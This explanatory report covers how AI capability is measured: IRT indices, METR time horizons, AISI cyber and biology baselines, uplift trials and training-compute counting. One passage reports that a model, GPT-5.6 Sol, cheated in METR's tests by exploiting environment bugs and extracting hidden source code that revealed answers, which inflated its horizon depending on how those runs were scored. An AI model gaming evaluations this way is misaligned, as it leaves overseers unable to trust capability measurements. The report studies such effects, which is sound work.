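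Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, traced the large gap to three tests: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The table supports this explanation. If we apply CAISI's weights to the nine tests shown, Opus 4.6 averages 70.7% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 63.1%. The whole difference comes from those three tests, and the two models are level on the other six, as DeepSeek claimed. The calculation is approximate because CAISI's fit also included older benchmarks.

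The gap may still be real, because several of the other tests are close to saturation. In an IRT fit, the information a task gives about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a task that the model solves half the time and about 0.03 for one that it solves 97% of the time. Mathematics therefore does little to separate these models, even though it has a fifth of the weight, and tests that are further from saturation largely determine their order. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off for benchmark designers. A thousand questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of ability precisely, while a thousand of mixed difficulty cover a wide range with more noise.

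Contamination could explain part of the disagreement. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 percentage points on CAISI's non-public PortBench, in which a model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language. It trailed by 5 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public. But the model also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public too, so contamination can't fully explain the disagreement.

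Brand and Lambert also objected to the test software. CAISI gave every model the same simple agent and a fixed token budget, whereas developers train their models to work in fuller coding tools such as Claude Code. They want testers to use the tools and prompts that each model works best with. This would probably raise scores, but it could raise the American models' scores more. Brand thinks the best open models are closer to the frontier in practice than Lambert does.

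Other critics pointed to different indices. CAISI's chart shows the gap between the two countries widening, while The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that the index run by the company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly constant gap. The outlet added that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI had already answered part of this charge in its evaluation, where it stated that it committed to its overall set of benchmarks beforehand and did not select them by their results. If so, it did not pick tests because DeepSeek failed them, but the tests may still not represent capability in general, and the verdict might change if one or two were removed. CAISI promised a fuller account of its method, and its July assessment of another Chinese model added some detail about the trend lines but no check on either point. The centre has since stopped publishing its research.

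### One model with two dates

The July report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), fitted separate IRT models for overall and cyber capability. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Overall, it was similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, so it was about six months behind. In cybersecurity it was similar to Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of about four months. Officials deciding how quickly to patch software need the cybersecurity figure.

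Much of China's apparent two-month gain, from DeepSeek V4 Pro's eight months behind to GLM-5.2's six, probably comes from GLM-5.2's better hacking score and from CAISI's change of tests. The 15 benchmarks in the July fit include a new cyber test but no abstract reasoning test. They therefore leave out ARC-AGI-2, one of the three tests that had counted most against DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the seven tests outside cybersecurity for which CAISI lists both Chinese models, their scores are within about two percentage points of each other.

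CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also tested the leading American models with some safeguards switched off, to measure their full capability. This is appropriate for comparing what the two countries' developers can build, but the public versions may refuse some of the same tasks.

Estimates of how many months China trails the US in AI have shaped the American debate. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), policymakers and AI leaders took comfort in estimates of six to twelve months until China's Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in front-end coding tests run by Arena, a company that ranks models largely by users' preferences. American models still led on ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into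 working attacks. NIST reported a score of 32% for Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 had scored 21%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38% and its Mythos Preview 57%.

Lambert (2026) warned in April, in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, that a single "distance" hides which capabilities the trailing models have. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* also objects to the single trend line. It argues that progress has come in three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and that the gap widens and narrows in cycles, so testers should judge each era's models on that era's benchmarks. If so, a lag measured at one point in a cycle is a poor guide to the lag over the next year.

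### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known public alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Google DeepMind paid for the paper and some of its staff helped to write it, although Epoch AI says that the index is its own independent product. For a model *m* and a benchmark *b*, the formula is

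performance(m, b) = σ(α_b [C_m − D_b])

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's overall difficulty. The slope α_b depends on how much the difficulty of the benchmark's tasks varies. When the tasks are about equally hard, the slope is steep, so scores climb from low to high over a small range of capability. CAISI's formula has no slope term because CAISI fits individual tasks and assumes that success on each one depends on ability in the same way. Epoch fits one score per benchmark. It accepts results reported by developers and benchmark creators, which gives it wider coverage than CAISI but less control over prompts and budgets.

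The units of the index are arbitrary, because Epoch could double every C_m and D_b, halve every slope and get the same predictions. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale was historically set by the freezing and boiling points of water.

For this reason, a one-point gain on the index multiplies the odds of a correct answer by different amounts on different benchmarks. In an early edition of the index, Epoch AI put GPT-4.1 at 136 and GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, at 150. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 38% and GPT-5 scored 87%, an 11-fold increase in the odds. On the easier tiers of FrontierMath, they scored 6% and 25%, a 5-fold increase. Epoch estimates that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, so a year of recent progress is about as large as the step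 from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.

Epoch AI also uses its index to estimate how many months open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the whole frontier. From January to May 2026, it found an average gap of 8 points and an average lag of four months. At 14 to 15 points a year, an 8-point gain should take nearly seven months. The lag is shorter mainly because Epoch re-estimates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counts an open model as level with an older frontier model if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of them. If the open model's best estimate has to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months.

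The 5% rule favours the trailing model when the data are uncertain, so noisier data make the gap look shorter. Epoch gives two more reasons its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. Epoch and CAISI also use different tests and define both "behind" and the group of trailing models differently, so on this evidence their estimates of four and eight months don't simply contradict each other.

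### Uneven abilities

A single score assumes that models differ mainly in how much ability they have, and much less in what kind. One way to check this is to look for models that fail easy tasks but solve much harder ones, which *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes as surprising under the theory. A model with this pattern can still have an ordinary total score. In CAISI's version of item response theory, models that have attempted the same tasks get the same ability estimate if their weighted totals are equal, whichever tasks they solved. More elaborate versions also estimate how sharply each task separates strong models from weak ones. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates in these versions.

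*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tested the assumption by giving every model four abilities instead of the one in Epoch's index. In the fitted model, these abilities corresponded to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks carried out with tools, and older question-answering tests. The version with four abilities predicted held-back scores much better than the version with one.

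Some of that advantage may come from including human test-takers, who find some puzzles easy that models find hard. The data are also sparse. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a result, and the average test-taker had about six scores. The fit did not settle on one answer until the researchers added assumptions, such as that a new release in a model family is usually better than the last. Even then, 4 of the 10 runs placed the human groups and some older models differently. The results are good evidence that a single score loses information, but much weaker evidence that these four abilities are the right replacement.

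Saturated and faulty benchmarks cause another problem. CAISI's and Epoch's formulas both assume that a capable enough model would score 100%. If a tenth of a benchmark's tasks are broken, scores stop near 90%, and the fit has to treat the broken tasks as very difficult rather than impossible. The Policy Lab's researchers suggest estimating the highest achievable score on each benchmark, as they already do for the score a model would get by guessing.

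### When old scores change

Any new result can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, and therefore the score of every model tested on it. OpenAI's o3 had an ECI score of 144.3 in the early edition and 147.3 in the May 2026 edition. Part of the rise is because Epoch used to score each reasoning setting separately and now publishes one score per model, based on its best result on each benchmark.

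GPT-5's score hardly changed, because Epoch uses that model to fix the index's scale. Its lead over o3, OpenAI's previous flagship reasoning model, therefore fell from 5.4 points to 2.7. At the index's yearly rate of increase, the lead shrank from about four and a half months of progress to a little over two. A government that had published the size of that lead in 2025 would have had to halve it a year later.

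Replacing a saturated test with a harder one brings a similar risk, because analysts can link the two only through models that took both. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) used six such models to link the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. When Costa converted the scores to log odds, as IRT does, a gain on the old test matched a gain of about the same size on the new one. In plain percentages, a one-point gain on the old test corresponded to 1.3 points on the new. With six models, the comparison could reliably detect only a stretch in the scale of about 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch would take about 23 models. The paper also cites simulations in which small or clustered samples of models made IRT rankings unstable. CAISI's 35 models come from a handful of developers, so that sample may also be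 clustered.

A regulator could avoid the revisions by freezing the tests, their weights and their estimated difficulties, then scoring each new model on that fixed scale. The scores would stay comparable until the frozen tests saturated. After that, the regulator would need new tests and enough older models still available to run on them.

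## Measuring models against people: task length, expert baselines and uplift trials

A 261-point lead on CAISI's scale means little to anyone who doesn't know the tests behind it. Most people have a better idea of what a day's skilled work is, or what someone with a doctorate in biology can do. Testers can therefore measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, in human working time, or compare its answers with an expert's. They can also measure how much better people do when they have a model to work with. All these methods need human participants, whose time is expensive and whose results vary considerably.

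### Turning working time into a scale

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The organisation METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and applies it mainly to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays contractors to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. The contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. If two people finish in one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For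 tasks without reliable times, METR uses estimates.

The model then attempts each task six to eight times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β[ln h − ln t])

Here t is the human time for the task, p is the model's chance of success, and σ is the same function as in CAISI's formula. A computer finds the values of h and β that best match the model's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives

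80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, its predicted success rate on a four-hour task is 40%, and its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

METR's formula is close to the one in item response theory, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people take to complete it, whereas CAISI estimates difficulty from the models' results. METR can therefore fit each model separately, so a new model's results don't change older models' horizons, though new tasks or new human times still do. On Epoch's index, a new model's results can change older models' scores.

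Because the formula uses logarithms, an increase from one minute to two minutes counts as the same gain as an increase from four hours to eight. Growth is then easiest to express as a doubling time. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year, which is about 2.8 for a doubling time of 8 months and about 5.9 for one of 4.7 months.

### METR's results

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. These are some of its 50% horizons:

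| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

The newer models' figures are probably a little high. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours.

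The long-run rise is far larger than the measurement error. Even if we take the top of GPT-4's interval and the bottom of Opus 4.5's, the horizon grew about 25-fold in under three years. The increase from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 is much less certain because their intervals overlap heavily. Comparing the two on shared tasks reduces the error somewhat, but one of METR's researchers wrote in January that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

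The growth rate depends on where the trend starts and on which tasks are in the suite.

| Trend begins | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

One reason the first row hardly changes is that METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. In the second row, the yearly factor rises from 4.6 to 6.9, mostly because METR changed the tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

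### What a 12-hour horizon means

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task may be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

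The times also come from people who are new to the work. METR compares its contractors to new hires or freelancers, and says that a professional who already knew the project would probably be faster. Unlike much paid work, its tasks are self-contained and software can grade them. In its January note on these limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because the models had trouble reading the screen.

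A 50% chance of success is too low for many uses. An 80% horizon is more helpful, but an employer or a hospital might want 99%. METR's researcher estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than the whole suite contains. Faulty tasks would also have to be much rarer than one in a hundred, or every model would appear to fall short of 99%.

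### The UK's series for cyberattacks

AISI applied the method to tasks that require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. It timed experts on more than a third of these tasks and used expert estimates for the others. Its headline figure is the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Over two years, the horizon would grow 8-fold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second. The newer trend starts with the first reasoning models in late 2024, whereas AISI's published chart of the eight-month trend goes back to 2023, so some of the change may come from leaving out the slower early period.

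The 4.7-month figure doesn't depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. AISI also fitted METR's software results at the 80% level and found a doubling time of 4.2 months, about 7 times a year. METR's figure of 17 times is for the 50% horizon and covers a period that begins earlier in 2024.

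Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both of AISI's trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend or an isolated jump. Two models are too few to tell, particularly when both are near the limit of what the test can measure.

To keep results comparable over time, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and uses simple agent software. This understates what the models can do, but if AISI lifts the limit, the best models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. As with ARC Prize's Standard harness, the capped result is suitable for measuring growth but not for finding the worst an attacker could do.

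AISI gets closer to that with its cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where the model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. Here AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and thinks performance would probably keep improving with more. A late version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, a gap that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. Mythos Preview also completed the second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

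The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested earlier did less well, so a measurement made before release can be out of date even if the model's name stays the same. The ranges are also easier than real targets because the attacker starts with access to the network and nobody defends it. AISI plans to add active defences.

### The ceiling

To find a model's horizon, testers need tasks that the model fails. AISI has only six cyber tasks that take experts eight hours or more, the longest taking 12 hours, and it has few measurements of how long people take on them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit. METR has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and it measured how long people took for only five. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

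In March, METR (2026) examined how inaccurate the human times might be. About 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, because an error that raises an estimate also makes it more likely to rank among the longest. This tends to inflate the best models' 50% horizons. Correcting for it might lower them by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

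Near the ceiling, a better model can get a shorter 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 failed a few tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. If it had solved them all, its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, though its 80% horizon would have almost doubled, to over two hours. The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, and failures on easy tasks make it flatter, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks.

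A few tasks can change the result just as much. Without the roughly 15% of its suite that METR has made public, Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model did so well on a few of the public research problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's analyst suspects that the drop reflects how sensitive the estimate is to a few tasks.

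In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, and the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task doesn't allow. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon METR (2026) obtained depended on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

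| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The choice of scoring rule alone makes the highest figure about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about 19 months of progress at a doubling time of 4.2 months. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR's usual rule makes sense for an employer who wants work done as instructed, but it may understate capability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated avoids assuming that it couldn't, but METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

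METR considered none of the figures robust, but it still used the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That judgment may well have been right. But if testers rely on the trend to interpret a new result, they can't also use that result to check whether the trend has changed.

### Longer tasks and messier work

For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used only five tasks to test capability, including a competition in AI research and a test of conceptual reasoning. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest results in November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, METR added much longer tasks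 and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These tasks are closer to researchers' daily work, but they are harder to grade. Someone at METR has to read each proposed evaluation and judge its quality, and another institute's staff might judge it differently. Testers who want reproducible scores will tend to choose tasks that software can check. Developers can also train models on such tasks more easily, so scores on them may rise faster than general ability.

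Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The horizons were far shorter on real research work. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend. These findings are a serious objection to reading METR's hours as hours of ordinary research. They are weaker evidence that the models improved slowly, because staff may give better models harder work, which would hold down the success rate.

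### Expert baselines

An expert baseline is the score that qualified people get on the same test as a model. AISI relied on such baselines for much of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 after two years of testing more than 30 frontier systems. AISI usually ran each task ten times per model. The report doesn't name the models, and it withholds details of the high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements.

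AISI wrote two private tests, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In 2022 the models' biology scores were about 40% below the experts' score, and by 2025 the best model's score was about 60% above it.

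These are relative figures. A score 60% above a 38% baseline is about 61%, or 23 percentage points higher. The relative lead also depends on how well the experts did. A perfect score would be 163% above the baseline in biology but only 108% above it in chemistry, so the two subjects' relative scores aren't directly comparable.

AISI also asked models and experts what to do when an experiment goes wrong. On the biology questions, experts scored 44% and the most advanced models scored about 83%, almost 90% higher. A model first beat the experts on these questions in mid-2024, and by the time of the report every frontier model AISI tested beat them. In mid-2025, models also overtook the experts on questions with photographs, such as images of bacterial colonies.

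In another test, models wrote protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and two AI graders scored them out of ten. A score below five meant the protocol lacked something essential. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI checked some of these protocols in a laboratory. Models were less successful at designing plasmids, which are circular pieces of DNA. They could find the necessary sequences but had trouble putting together a complete design.

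AISI grouped cybersecurity tasks by the experience a person would need: one to three years for apprentice tasks, three to ten for practitioner tasks, and at least ten for expert tasks. The best models' success rate on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% in 2025. That year AISI also tested the first model that could complete at least one expert task. This is a lower bar than matching an expert, who would be expected to complete many of them. The labels are also inconsistent, because the same report's summary of milestones describes apprentice level as less than one year of experience.

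AI models' success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. Some of AISI's figures may be too low, since two weeks of work on capability elicitation raised one model's cyber score by nearly 10 percentage points.

An expert baseline can show when models overtake people on a particular test, but once every new model beats the experts, a government learns little from the next one doing so. The comparison also depends on which experts took the test and how long they had. A model that beats them on written questions may still be unable to do their job.

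According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), officials will use the results in making policy and in dealing with AI companies. The government prefers regulators to respond flexibly to new capabilities rather than follow rigid rules, so the results inform officials' judgement but don't trigger any duties. AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions. Within two months, the February analysis had nearly halved the report's estimate of the cyber doubling time.

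### What a randomised trial measures

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare how well they do. Random assignment evens out differences in skill and motivation on average. If the group with the model does better by more than chance would explain, the model is the likely cause.

The result of an uplift trial depends as much on the comparison group as on the model. Most people can already search the internet, so internet access alone is usually the fairest comparison. In one AISI study, non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, that odds ratio would mean about 54% of the model group did.

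Novices with a feasible protocol can still fail at the experiment, because handling living cells takes skills that are hard to learn from text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices in a laboratory, in the largest and longest trial of its kind.

Researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks, which together stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training but no scientific instructions, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use.

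The participants knew which group they were in. To hide this from the people judging the results, two coordinators collected the samples under code numbers and mixed the groups together. The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial began and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group, so they couldn't pick whichever result looked most striking.

The main outcome was completing all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Four people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the novices' chances to about a quarter or multiplied them by 2.6.

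That interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore poor evidence that the models gave no help, although it counts against the very large effect they had planned for.

Other results suggest some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A combined analysis estimated that the AI group's success on a typical task was 1.4 times the internet group's, with an interval from 0.74 to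 2.62. The researchers devised that analysis after the trial because few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

In the trial, the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, but AISI reported that heavier users were more likely to succeed in its internal laboratory studies. Such comparisons can mislead, because keen participants may both work harder and ask more questions.

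### Slow and expensive, but hard to replace

Hong and colleagues needed a fully equipped laboratory and nearly 24,000 hours of participants' scheduled time, and with success rates this low, they would have needed more of both participants and time to reliably detect a doubling. A trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, by the usual approximation and with the one-sided test they used. A smaller trial could use easier tasks or count partial progress, but officials would learn less from it about whether a novice can complete the whole task.

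The models also changed during the trial. GPT-5 arrived on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so participants used different models at different stages. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was over three times GPT-5's. Trials like this can't cover every release, and their results soon describe replaced models.

A benchmark could keep up with new models and show that one answers questions about laboratory work better than people with doctorates do, but it can't show whether a beginner would ask the right questions, recognise a wrong answer or have the manual skill to use a correct one. The researchers chose the models in the trial partly because they did well on biology benchmarks.

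At Seoul, ministers wanted to know when a model could "meaningfully assist" someone in making a biological weapon. A trial directly measures how much help that person would get, which a biology test score or a time horizon does not. But Hong and colleagues studied ordinary novices and gave them the materials and the laboratory. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, which might involve better tools or people more skilled at using AI.

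Estimates of uplift can vary widely without a comparison group. METR spent from August to October 2026 inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In informal polls, some employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because a speedup for one person doesn't mean an equal speedup for the whole company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check that figure as they could check a published trial, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration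 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

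## Counting training compute as a stand-in for capability

A figure for training compute, unlike a test score, is available before the model exists, because the developer has to reserve the chips and prepare the data in advance. But compute only measures what went into a model, so a regulator still has to work out what the model can do.

### Two ways to count

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two usual methods. Outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

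One method starts from the model. A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each token of training text, the computer uses every parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, which costs 2 operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters to improve the prediction costs about twice as much again. The total is 6 operations per parameter per token:

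C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second in the number format most common in training. If they ran at 40% of that, they would have needed about 68 days, or 5.88 million seconds:

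16,384 × (5.88 × 10⁶) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The 40% utilisation figure is an assumption. Utilisation in language model training usually lies between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the 68-day duration, but not the utilisation, could estimate the total at anywhere from 1.9 × 10²⁵ to 5.7 × 10²⁵.

The model-based formula underestimates compute because it leaves out the work of relating the tokens in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. The underestimate is small for Llama 3.1 405B, because only about 5% of its training used very long texts. A detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 6% more than the formula. The formula can greatly overestimate compute for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model uses a tenth of them, entering the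 full number gives ten times the right answer.

The hardware method needs the right peak chip speed, which roughly doubles when developers store each number in half as many bits. It also counts all the computation the chips did, including any that did not go into the final model.

For 23 models whose developers had published enough information to use both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Developers' largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so even a factor of two is only about half a year's growth. Either method is therefore accurate enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next, but not to reliably determine whether a model close to a compute threshold is above or below it.

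Some estimates are even less reliable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) include an annex of worked examples. One uses chip-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50% to estimate that an unnamed language model with a billion parameters took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The model-based formula would give that total only if the developer had used about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the largest number in any other example. Either the real utilisation was much lower than 50%, or the chips were also doing work that the formula doesn't count, such as running a larger model for the small one to learn from.

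### What goes into the total

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Synthetic data is training material written by another model or an earlier version of the same one. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, while Erben and colleagues would count less.

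| Use of compute | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model after pre-training | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | Need not count | Leave out if other models could reuse the data |
| Training models that the developer then merges | Count | Count a shared starting model once, plus each model's extra training |
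| Training a larger model for this one to imitate | Need not count | Leave out |
| Failed experiments | Need not count | Leave out |

If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. Erben and colleagues object that such data is like any other dataset, which a developer can store and reuse. They also want companies that generate their own data to be treated the same as those that get it elsewhere, and a buyer may be unable to find out how much compute was used to make the data. Their proposal is hard to reconcile with the Act, which names synthetic data generation. A weakness of the Commission's exemption for public data is that a developer could lower its compute total by publishing the data.

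The disagreement over combined models can matter more than any counting error. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten existing models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission's rule appears to give a total of 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues would by default use the largest single total, 10²⁵, because combining models mostly pools their existing abilities. They admit that a developer could exploit this to hide compute, but knew of no evidence that any had.

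In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler propose counting only the compute used in pre-training. (The Joint Research Centre's study, which Heim also worked on, has the same title.) At the time, they could argue that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the language models they knew of, and that developers repeat fine-tuning too often to keep measuring the compute it uses. Newer kinds of training after pre-training use much more compute, so leaving them out is harder to defend now.

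These newer methods can also cause the model-based formula to undercount compute. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind trained to play Go, learned from games against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while learning from it took about 10¹¹ FLOP. A formula that counts only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute, whereas the hardware method would include it.

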